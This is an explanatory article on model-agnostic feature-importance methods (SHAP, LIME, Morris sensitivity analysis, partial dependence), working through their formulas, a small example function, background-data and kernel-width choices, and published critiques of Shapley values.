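# SHAP, LIME, Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots: how they rank a model's inputs and when they agree

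## What it means to rank a model's inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots are methods for finding out which inputs most affect the output of a trained machine-learning model. Morris sensitivity analysis is named after the statistician Max Morris, and a partial dependence plot graphs a model's average output against one of its inputs. An engineer might use these methods to decide which sensors to leave out of a model, and a doctor might use them to see why a model rates one patient as high-risk. Each method can rank the inputs from most to least important, but the rankings for the same model do not always match.

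For this purpose, a trained model is a function that takes a row of d numbers, x1 to xd, and returns one number, f(x). Each input is a feature, such as a patient's heart rate or the inlet temperature of a turbine. The output may be a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, or, if the model sorts cases into classes, a score or probability for one class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same definition in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, and assume nothing about the internal form of f. It could be a formula with six weights or a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and which nobody can understand by reading it.

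A model with six weights needs little explanation. For much larger models, people use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. The four methods are also model-agnostic, meaning they need only to give the model inputs and read its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, argued for this approach on practical grounds, because a method that treats the model as a black box will also work on models that nobody has built yet. The drawbacks are computing time and some noise, because the method has to run the model many times and often estimates its scores from a sample of runs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that low-noise model-agnostic explanations for a data set of 3,939 kidney patients would have taken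 almost two days of processor time.

### Three questions about one feature

"Which inputs matter most?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely. For example, suppose a model adds 2 points to a patient's risk score for every beat per minute of heart rate, whatever the other features are. The average heart rate in the data is 70, and the patient being assessed has a heart rate of 72.

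SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction among the features. If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from its mean. For example, if heart rate has a weight of 2 and a mean of 70, a heart rate of 72 contributes 2 × (72 − 70), or 4 points, to the patient's score. A heart rate of exactly 70 contributes zero.

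LIME comes closer to measuring how the score would change if the heart rate were a little different. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the outputs at inputs near the patient's own. In this case the fit would recover the slope of 2 points per beat, even for the patient at 70, whose SHAP contribution is zero.

A third measure is how much the score changes over the feature's whole range. If heart rates in the data run from 50 to 120, the score rises by 140 points. Morris sensitivity analysis moves one feature at a time from many starting points across the range and summarizes the resulting changes as a number. A partial dependence plot draws the average response as a curve, which here is a straight line. The same feature of the same model can therefore get a 4, a 2 or a 140, and all three are correct. For a weighted sum, anyone who knows the data can convert one number into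 another. No such conversion exists when a feature's effect is nonlinear or depends on the value of another feature (an interaction).

The methods measure different things partly because they were developed in different fields. Morris's method, the oldest, came from outside machine learning. He introduced it in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, which deals with computer simulations of physical systems that have many inputs and are too complicated for mathematical analysis. Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy function approximation* as a way to interpret models built from many small decision trees, and remarked that they would work for any "black box" method. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME in 2016 to help people judge whether to trust a classifier's individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP, which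 uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature.

### From one prediction to a whole model

SHAP and LIME give local explanations, each covering a single prediction. Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots give global explanations, which summarise the model's behaviour over many inputs or a whole input range. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out when they introduced LIME that features that matter globally may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa.

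To set SHAP beside Morris, then, someone has to turn many local explanations into one global ranking. The usual recipe is to compute the attributions (the numbers a method assigns to the features) for many rows of data, drop the signs and take the average. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, write it out for SHAP. If φ(i, j) is the SHAP value of feature j in row i, and there are m rows, the global importance of feature j is

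I(j) = ( |φ(1, j)| + |φ(2, j)| + … + |φ(m, j)| ) / m

and the ranking lists the features from the largest I(j) to the smallest. Dropping the signs is essential. In the heart-rate example, patients above 70 have positive contributions and patients below 70 negative ones, and a plain average over all of them comes to zero however strongly the model responds to heart rate.

LIME's weights can be combined in a similar way. For text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues scored each word by adding up its absolute weights across all the explained documents and taking the square root of the sum. They used the score to choose which explanations to show a person, but it also ranks the words. Taking a square root doesn't change the order, so the ranking is the same as the one from averaging absolute weights over the same documents.

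Averaging a feature's effects can hide important information. For example, among 100 patients, feature A might move the prediction by 10 points for one patient and not at all for the other 99, while feature B moves it by 1 point, up or down, for every patient. The average sizes of these effects are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks far above A, even though A's effect is ten times as large as B's for that one patient. In a mortality data set of 14,407 people and 79 features, Lundberg and colleagues found risk factors with a large effect on the predictions for a small number of people. They found them by examining many local explanations together, which preserves more information than a list of averages.

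The ranking also depends on which rows are used. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) defines global SHAP importance as an average over the training data, while Kim and colleagues allow any "explanation sample". A hospital that averages over its intensive-care patients may well get a different ranking from one that averages over all its patients, even if both use the same model.

Morris sensitivity analysis needs none of this, because it directly produces one set of scores for the whole input range. Partial dependence is also global, but it produces a curve for each input, so ranking the inputs requires choosing how to reduce each curve to a number, such as the difference between its highest and lowest points.

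### One library, four explainers

These methods have such different origins that they might never have appeared in the same results table without software that offers them together. InterpretML, an open-source Python package from Microsoft, does this. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) divide the package's contents into "glassbox" models, which a person can read directly, and "blackbox" techniques for explaining any other model. The OECD's *InterpretML* page, part of a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists eight techniques. Four are glassbox models, and four are labelled "blackbox explainer": SHAP, LIME, Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence.

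Easy comparison was one of the package's design principles. Nori and colleagues reasoned that the field was new and that users would have to try several methods to find one that suited them, so they gave every method the same commands and display. A user who has run one of the four can run the other three with a few more lines of code. The package builds on existing ones, including lime, shap and SALib (a library for sensitivity analysis), rather than using newly written versions of the methods.

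InterpretML's worked example, *Explain Blackbox Regressors*, does this on a data set of diabetes patients. It also shows what model-agnostic means in practice. The model has two stages. The first replaces the patients' measurements with weighted mixtures of them, and the second, a random forest, makes a prediction from the mixtures. The forest never receives blood pressure or body mass index directly, but the explainers treat the two stages as one function from the original measurements to the prediction, so their scores refer to quantities a doctor would recognise.

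The example lists LIME and SHAP under "Local Explanations" and uses them to explain the predictions for five patients. It lists Morris and partial dependence under "Global Explanations" and uses them to describe the model as a whole. The code's local and global results can't be compared directly, so anyone who runs it has to average the LIME and SHAP results over many more than five patients before checking whether the four rankings agree.

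### The model and the world

All four methods describe the model. How much their results apply to real patients or turbines depends on how well the model has captured them, and even a very accurate model may have captured the wrong relationships for the purpose. For example, if entering a lower heart rate reduces a model's risk score, that doesn't indicate what would happen if a drug slowed the patient's heart, unless heart rate is a cause of the risk.

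Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use small artificial worlds whose causes they specified to show how a feature's SHAP score can differ from its effect on the outcome. In one world, the outcome causes a feature, as an infection causes a fever. A model that predicts the outcome relies heavily on that feature, so SHAP scores it high, but changing the feature would not change the outcome. In another, X1 affects the outcome only through X2. A model with access to both needs only X2, so X1 gets a low SHAP score even though changing it would change the outcome a great deal. Flaxman and colleagues then compared SHAP scores with the true effects of intervening on each feature in eight settings, with 500 random worlds in each. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is well above zero but too weak to justify choosing a treatment by SHAP score.

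They also used data from a real experiment, in which a retailer had sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. They added a column containing the outcome plus some noise. The model's predictions became nearly perfect, and SHAP ranked the added column first. This ranking correctly describes the model, which relied almost entirely on that column, but it is useless for deciding how to get more visitors. Even FADO, the method that Flaxman and colleagues had built to estimate causal effects, wrongly gave the column a large effect.

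An explanation is sometimes useful because it reveals a difference between the model and the world. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, which does not make an animal a wolf. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without LIME's explanations of what the classifier used and then with them. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

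The literature often warns that these methods describe the model, not necessarily the real world. Friedman wrote that his tools can provide information about the real relationship between inputs and outcome to the extent that the model reflects it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, cautions that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something that nobody measured. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), business researchers typically use SHAP and LIME to infer the direction and strength of a feature's effect. Both inferences are reasonable if they are about the feature's effect on the model's prediction.

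### A function small enough to check

With a real model nobody knows the right ranking in advance, which makes it hard to see why two methods differ. A formula is easier to follow. Let the trained model be

f = 3x1 + 5x2² + 8x3x4

where the four features are independent of one another and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The formula is the whole model, so questions about causes in the world do not arise. Independence removes another complication, because with correlated features there is more than one defensible way to compute a SHAP value. The average output is 5/3: x2² averages 1/3, and the other two terms average zero.

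The term 3x1 is linear, so raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output whatever the starting values of x1 and the other features. Raising x1 from the bottom of its range to the top adds 6.

The term 5x2² equals 5 at both ends of x2's range and 0 in the middle, so increasing x2 lowers the output when x2 is negative and raises it when x2 is positive. Near zero, small changes in x2 barely change the output. Kim and colleagues used a similar function, a squared term plus a linear one, to prove that a feature can have high SHAP importance but no overall direction of effect.

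The term 8x3x4 is an interaction. Raising x3 by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the output when x4 is 1, subtracts 0.8 when x4 is −1, and has no effect when x4 is 0. The term has the largest coefficient of the three, but x3's rank depends on how a method handles x4 while measuring the effect of x3. Swapping x3 and x4 leaves the function unchanged, so the two must tie in any global ranking that treats all features alike, and any gap between them can only be sampling error.

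## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

For the inputs (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), the example function returns 5.5. Its average over all inputs is 5/3, or about 1.67, so this prediction is 3.83 above average. SHAP divides that 3.83 among the four features, and some of the shares may be negative. The shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute different amounts.

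### The Shapley value

Imagine learning the features of one input row one at a time. At the start, the best guess at the model's output is its average. Each new feature changes the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the prediction. How much a feature changes the guess often depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. For feature i in a model with M features, it is

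φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, called a coalition, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) estimates the output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change that feature i makes by joining them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For example, four features have 24 possible orders. x1 comes first in six of them, so the empty coalition has a weight of 1/4. In two of the 24, only x2 comes before x1, so the coalition {x2} has a weight of 1/12.

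In every order, the changes add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the Shapley values do too. Many other ways of dividing the total would also add up. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three further properties that together leave only this one:

- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same change to every coalition get the same score.
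- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present.

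These theorems prove that the formula is unique once v is fixed. They do not determine v, and most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Suppose a model predicts a medical outcome from age and weight, and the patient is three years old. To find the contribution of age alone, SHAP treats the weight as unknown by averaging the model's predictions over many possible weights. It can take those weights from all the patients in the data or only from other three-year-olds.

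The marginal value function, also called interventional, takes them from everyone:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here E means an average, x_S is the row's own values for the features in S, and X_rest is the values of the other features in randomly chosen rows. The conditional value function, also called observational, uses only rows that match the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two agree when the features are independent. Otherwise they generally give different Shapley values, and researchers have argued over which is right.

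An advantage of the marginal version is that it always gives a value of zero to a feature the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so that feature's marginal Shapley value was zero. Its conditional value was not zero, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use.

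Some people want a score for a feature the model doesn't use. If a lender's model leaves out race but uses postcodes that closely track it, a conditional score for race can expose the link. The conditional version also avoids unrealistic inputs. The marginal version might run the model on a three-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms, although the model has learned nothing about such patients and its output may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration by Slack and others that a dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic inputs. Slack's team built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so SHAP made the models look fair.

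The conditional version requires estimating how the features depend on one another for every possible coalition, which is a large modelling task. It is also sensitive to duplicate features. Suppose two independent features, A and B, contribute 4 and 6 to a prediction, and someone adds a column C that exactly copies B. The conditional scores become 4 for A and 3 each for B and C, so A moves from second place to first, even if the model never uses C.

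Kumar and colleagues called the choice a catch-22. Chen and colleagues replied that each version suits a different purpose, and tested this on two problems. For the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value, and reset them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model, resetting a feature to its average lowers the prediction by exactly its marginal score.

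In the other test, Chen and colleagues aimed to learn about the world. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. However, marginal scores did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

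The marginal version is better for ranking a given model's inputs because it measures how the model uses each one, but it does not show which inputs matter in general. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third of ten features in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two.

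### SHAP on the example function

The features of the example function are independent, so both value functions give the same answer. For the row (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), the attributions are:

- x1 gets 3 × 0.5 = **1.5**. Its average contribution is zero, and no other feature affects it.
- x2 gets 0 − 5/3 = **−1.67**. The term 5x2² is zero here, but it averages 1.67, so x2 makes the prediction lower than it would otherwise be.
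- x3 and x4 get **2** each. Their term is 8 × 1 × 0.5 = 4. If x3 arrives before x4, it changes nothing, because the unknown x4 averages zero. If x3 arrives after x4, it adds the whole 4. Each happens in half of the orders, so the average is 2, and the same reasoning applies to x4.

The total is 1.5 − 1.67 + 2 + 2 = 3.83, as it should be.

The equal split of the product follows a general rule. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) describes Shapley values as the result of breaking the model into parts that each depend on one feature, a pair of features, or a larger group, and dividing each part equally among its features. For independent features, this gives the same values as SHAP. As a result, x3 and x4 tie in every row, even here, where x3 is twice as far from its average as x4.

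*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls the equal split a bias and gives the example of x1x2² as both features go from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature half. The alternative is to move both features together in small steps and credit each with the change it causes. This gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, because the output is more sensitive to the squared feature. That seems reasonable if the features do move together, but other paths would give other shares. Both methods split 8x3x4 equally when the features start from zero.

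Averaged over all inputs, the absolute attributions are 1.5 for x1, 1.28 for x2, and 1.0 each for x3 and x4. This global ranking reverses the order in the single row, where x3 and x4 had the largest attributions and x1 the smallest. The product has an average absolute size of 2, more than any other term, but x3 and x4 come last because SHAP splits it between them.

Even with equal splitting, measuring size differently can change the ranking. Shapley effects apply the same formula to the variance of the output, a measure of spread based on squared distances from the average. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) notes that they too divide an interaction equally. *Regional Explanations* (2026) prefers Shapley effects to averages of local scores, partly because Shapley effects can never be negative. In the example function, x1 accounts for 3 units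 of variance, x2 for 2.22 and the product for 7.11, or 3.56 each for x3 and x4, which move from last place to first. The product is usually small but occasionally as large as 8, and squaring gives those large values more weight.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With a real model there is no formula to work from, so software has to estimate the attributions by running the model. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, does this in four steps:

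1. Choose some coalitions. One might be {x1, x3}, with x2 and x4 absent.
2. For each coalition, combine the row with background data, a set of reference rows. For {x1, x3}, keep x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 1, copy x2 and x4 from a background row, and run the model. Repeat this for every background row and average the outputs. In this case the average is about 1.5 + 1.67 + 0 = 3.17.
3. Give each coalition a weight. If it contains s of the M features, the weight is (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three get 0.25 and coalitions of two get 0.125.
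4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the averages from step 2, using a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

The formula in step 3 gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, so in practice the regression has to match those two exactly. This makes the attributions add up to the right total. The weights favour very small and large coalitions. With 15 features, a coalition of one counts about 1,700 times as much as a coalition of seven. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values.

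They defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but step 2 copies in values for the absent features without checking whether they fit the known ones. KernelSHAP therefore computes the marginal value function, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction would take about 100,000 runs of the model. Thirty features have more than a billion. KernelSHAP then has to use a sample of them, so its scores vary somewhat from run to run.

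TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees, so it works only on tree-based models. Each branching point in a tree tests one feature. If that feature is present, TreeSHAP follows the branch the row would take. If it is absent, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Suppose a tree predicts 10 if heart rate is above 100 and 2 otherwise, and 30% of the training patients were above 100. With heart rate absent, the value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. TreeSHAP tracks all the coalitions in one pass through each tree and sums the results across trees.

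The calculation is exact in that it includes every coalition, but the branch weights are estimated from the training data. These weights approximate the conditional value function, though a feature that appears in no tree still gets a score of zero. Another form of TreeSHAP uses background rows to compute the marginal version, so two people who both report TreeSHAP scores may have measured different things.

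InterpretML's example uses KernelSHAP to explain its diabetes model. The model's random forest receives mixtures of the patients' measurements, so TreeSHAP applied directly to the forest would score those mixtures rather than the individual measurements.

### The choice of background data

The background rows determine what SHAP compares a prediction with. They could be the whole training set, a sample of it, or a single row, such as the average patient. Molnar discusses this choice in a 2025 post in the newsletter *Mindful Modeler*, subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA". A height of two metres is far above the general population's average, so it could get a large attribution if the background is the public. If the background is professional basketball players, the attribution would be close to zero because that height is ordinary among them.

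InterpretML's example uses a single background row containing the median of each feature. This is fast because each coalition needs only one run of the model. But the attributions add up to the prediction minus the model's output for that row, which may be far from the average output.

In the example function, every median is zero, and the output for a row of zeros is 0, not 1.67. The table shows how the scores change.

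| Feature | Attribution at (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), full background | Attribution at the same row, median background | Mean absolute value, full background | Mean absolute value, median background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | −1.67 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only x2's scores change, but this moves it from second place to first in the global ranking. x2 gets credit for the difference between 5x2² and its average with the full background, and for all of 5x2² with the median row.

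A less typical background row can change the attributions more. With the single row (0, 0, 1, 1), the attribution of x3 falls from 2 to 0, because x3 is 1 in both the background row and the row being explained, and that of x4 goes from 2 to −4. The model and the prediction are unchanged. A SHAP ranking is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare with a ranking from another method, without knowing which background was used.

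### Objections to Shapley values as importance scores

Even with a suitable background and no sampling error, a feature's share of a prediction may not be what people mean by its importance. De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, considered the model 1000x1 + 50x2 + 50x3, in which every feature averages zero. For the row (0, 0, 2), SHAP gives x3 a score of 100 and x1 zero, because x1 is at its average, even though x1 has the largest coefficient. Their own method, which measures how much knowing a feature's value changes the probability of the output, ranks x1 first. The problem mostly disappears in a global ranking, because x1 is rarely so close to its average. Over many rows, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 800 for x1 and 40 for each of the others.

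Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value is a poor guide to action. In the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages zero, a person with x = 1 has a SHAP value of +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the model's output further, but the output is already at its maximum. They also question the additivity property, quoting a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity suits models that are sums of separate effects, but in a product of independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same SHAP value, whatever the features' values. Chen and colleagues' reply covers only the choice between value functions, so it does not address these points.

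Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have made a more fundamental objection since 2023, based on logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, where removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They showed that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

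Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each equal to 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever x2 is. If x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 0.75. For the row (1, 1), fixing x1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets zero, while x2 gets 0.25 even though it is irrelevant when x1 is 1.

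Such cases also occur in published models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree and 82 of the 486 possible inputs to the second. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed examples with continuous outputs.

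One reply is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva considered this and rejected it, saying they could not see what the scores could mean without misleading people. In the two-feature example, though, the meaning is fairly clear. The zero means that learning x1 moves the guess up as often as down, by the same amount. Many users would probably misread it as "x1 did not matter for this prediction". Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

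The objection also concerns single predictions, whereas a global ranking averages over many. Over the four possible inputs in the example, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Ranking x2 first is reasonable here because the largest change in the model's output, from −0.5 to 1.5, comes from changing x2 alone.

The critics would keep the Shapley formula and change the value function, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes as the source of the problem. Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for the iris flower data set to 0 for images of handwritten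 digits, so their report of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the smaller data sets.

For a model with a continuous output, the replacement needs a tolerance, because fixing only some of the features rarely guarantees the exact prediction. In the example function at (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), leaving any one feature free allows the output to change by at least 4.5. If the tolerance is below 4.5, guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing all four features, so each gets a score of 1/4 and the scores give no ranking.

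## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear regression to many runs of the model, but it weights the runs differently. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as the special case of LIME that uses Shapley weights and no penalty for complexity. LIME usually weights each run by how close its input is to the instance, the row whose prediction it explains. These weights do not satisfy the Shapley properties, so LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

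### The objective

LIME imitates the trained model f with a surrogate model g, which is simple enough to read. It looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates f near the instance, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a linear surrogate, Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

The sum runs over artificial rows z. The surrogate receives z′, a simplified version of z. For a text classifier, z′ might be a list of ones and zeros showing which of the document's words are present, even if f works with something less readable. The weight of each row is

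π(z) = exp( −D² / σ² )

where D is the row's distance from the instance and σ is the kernel width. A row identical to the instance has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero with distance. A small σ confines the fit to a small neighbourhood, while a large one spreads it over most of the data.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty so that the surrogate could use at most K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they chose the features with a lasso and then refitted the regression using only those.

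"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on classifiers that used at most 10 words for any one product review, so the words that mattered were known. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a model uses, but the test did not check whether LIME ranks them correctly.

### The algorithm for tabular data

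The documentation of the LIME package gives default settings for each step. Leaving aside the package's treatment of continuous features, the steps are:

1. Draw 5,000 artificial rows. Each feature's values come from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Run the model on every row.
3. Divide each feature by its standard deviation, measure each row's distance d from the instance, and give the row a weight of exp(−d² / 2w²), where w is the kernel width.
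4. Select up to 10 features and fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. The default is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly.
5. List the coefficients in order of absolute size.

The draws in step 1 centre on the average row of the training data, not on the instance. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar considers this a problem, but adds that if the model's output barely changes near the instance, rows from further away at least give the regression some differences to learn from. An option in the package centres the draws on the instance instead.

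Drawing each feature separately also produces unrealistic rows. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that if each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, LIME creates people with two occupations or none. InterpretML's *Explain Blackbox Classifiers*, a worked example on census data, splits categories into columns this way before running LIME. Telling the package which columns are categories prevents this, but LIME still draws each category independently of the other features.

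The limit on the number of features can also change the ranking, because a feature that step 4 leaves out effectively scores zero. When the limit is above six, the package fits all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value. If the values are standardised, a feature at its average has a value of zero, so it can drop out even if the model responds strongly to it.

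Published studies often depart from the defaults. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 artificial rows and a kernel width of 0.1. For ten features, the package defaults are 5,000 rows and a width of 2.4. The "LIME scores" in two papers may therefore measure quite different things.

### What a coefficient means

By default, the package also splits every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The surrogate receives a 1 if a sample's heart rate is in the same bin as the patient's and a 0 otherwise, rather than the heart rate itself. The coefficient is then roughly the average prediction when heart rate is in the patient's bin minus the average when it isn't.

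For the model that adds 2 points per beat per minute, suppose the average heart rates in the four bins are 55, 64, 73 and 88. A patient at 72 is in the third bin. The other three bins average 69, so the coefficient is 2 × (73 − 69), or 8 points. A patient at 77 in the same bin also gets 8. If the top bin starts at 78, a patient at 79 gets 2 × (88 − 64), or 48, where 64 is the average of the other three bins. Going from 77 to 79 adds only 4 points to the model's output but makes the coefficient six times as large.

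Without bins, the coefficient is a slope. The package standardises the features before the regression, so, as Patel points out, the coefficient is the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 15, the slope of 2 points per beat becomes 30 points per standard deviation for every patient. This helps with ranking, because otherwise a temperature's score would depend on whether it was measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

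SHAP gives the patient at 72 a score of 4, in points of the model's output. LIME's 30 is in points per standard deviation, so their sizes can't be compared directly. To compare the two methods, Patel divided each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions in the same explanation. Salih and colleagues urge caution in reading LIME's coefficients as the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay fixed. When features are correlated, such a change may never happen in practice.

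### Kernel width

The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The R version of the package omits the 0.75, according to Kopper in *LIME and Neighborhood*. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME.

The default neighbourhood is large with or without bins. With the default bins, the squared distance in step 3 is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the instance's. However many features there are, even a row that differs in all of them has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the instance itself. Without bins, the default width is more than one standard deviation when there are two or more features, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this is too wide to be truly local.

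Kopper showed how much the width can matter, using a random forest trained on a sine-like relationship. At one point on the curve, a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve there. A width of 2 gave +0.64, which is the slope of a line through the whole wave and has the wrong sign at that point.

In another experiment, the true slope for one feature was 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope. Wider kernels blended the two slopes, and narrower ones gave coefficients that varied widely from run to run because too few rows had any weight. The range of good widths shrank as the function became more complicated. For a model that was linear everywhere, any width worked unless it was too small.

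Kopper suggests using the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. This is sensible, but it requires repeated runs, and the best width for one instance may be wrong for the next. *Green LIME* (2025) also recommends a small width for highly nonlinear models, but notes that users often cannot tell how nonlinear their model is. *Regional Explanations* compared two widths on a random forest trained on German credit data and found that the coefficients varied. Nobody knows the true local importance of a feature in such a model, so there was no way to tell which width was better.

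### LIME on the example function

At (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), the example function can show the effect of width exactly. Without bins and with a very narrow kernel, LIME recovers the slope in each direction:

- x1 has a slope of **3** everywhere.
- x2 has a slope of 10x2, which is **0** at this point.
- x3 has a slope of 8x4, or **4**.
- x4 has a slope of 8x3, or **8**.

With a wider kernel, each coefficient is the average slope over the weighted artificial rows. These rows come from a distribution centred on zero, so widening the kernel moves their weighted average from the instance towards zero. If the width is w standard deviations, the x3 coefficient falls to 4 / (1 + w²) and the x4 coefficient to 8 / (1 + w²). The table gives the values for a large sample, ignoring the slight shrinkage from ridge regression. The last column, local R², measures how well the surrogate fits.

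| Kernel width, in standard deviations | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Local R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 (default for four features) | 3 | 0 | 1.23 | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| Very large | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

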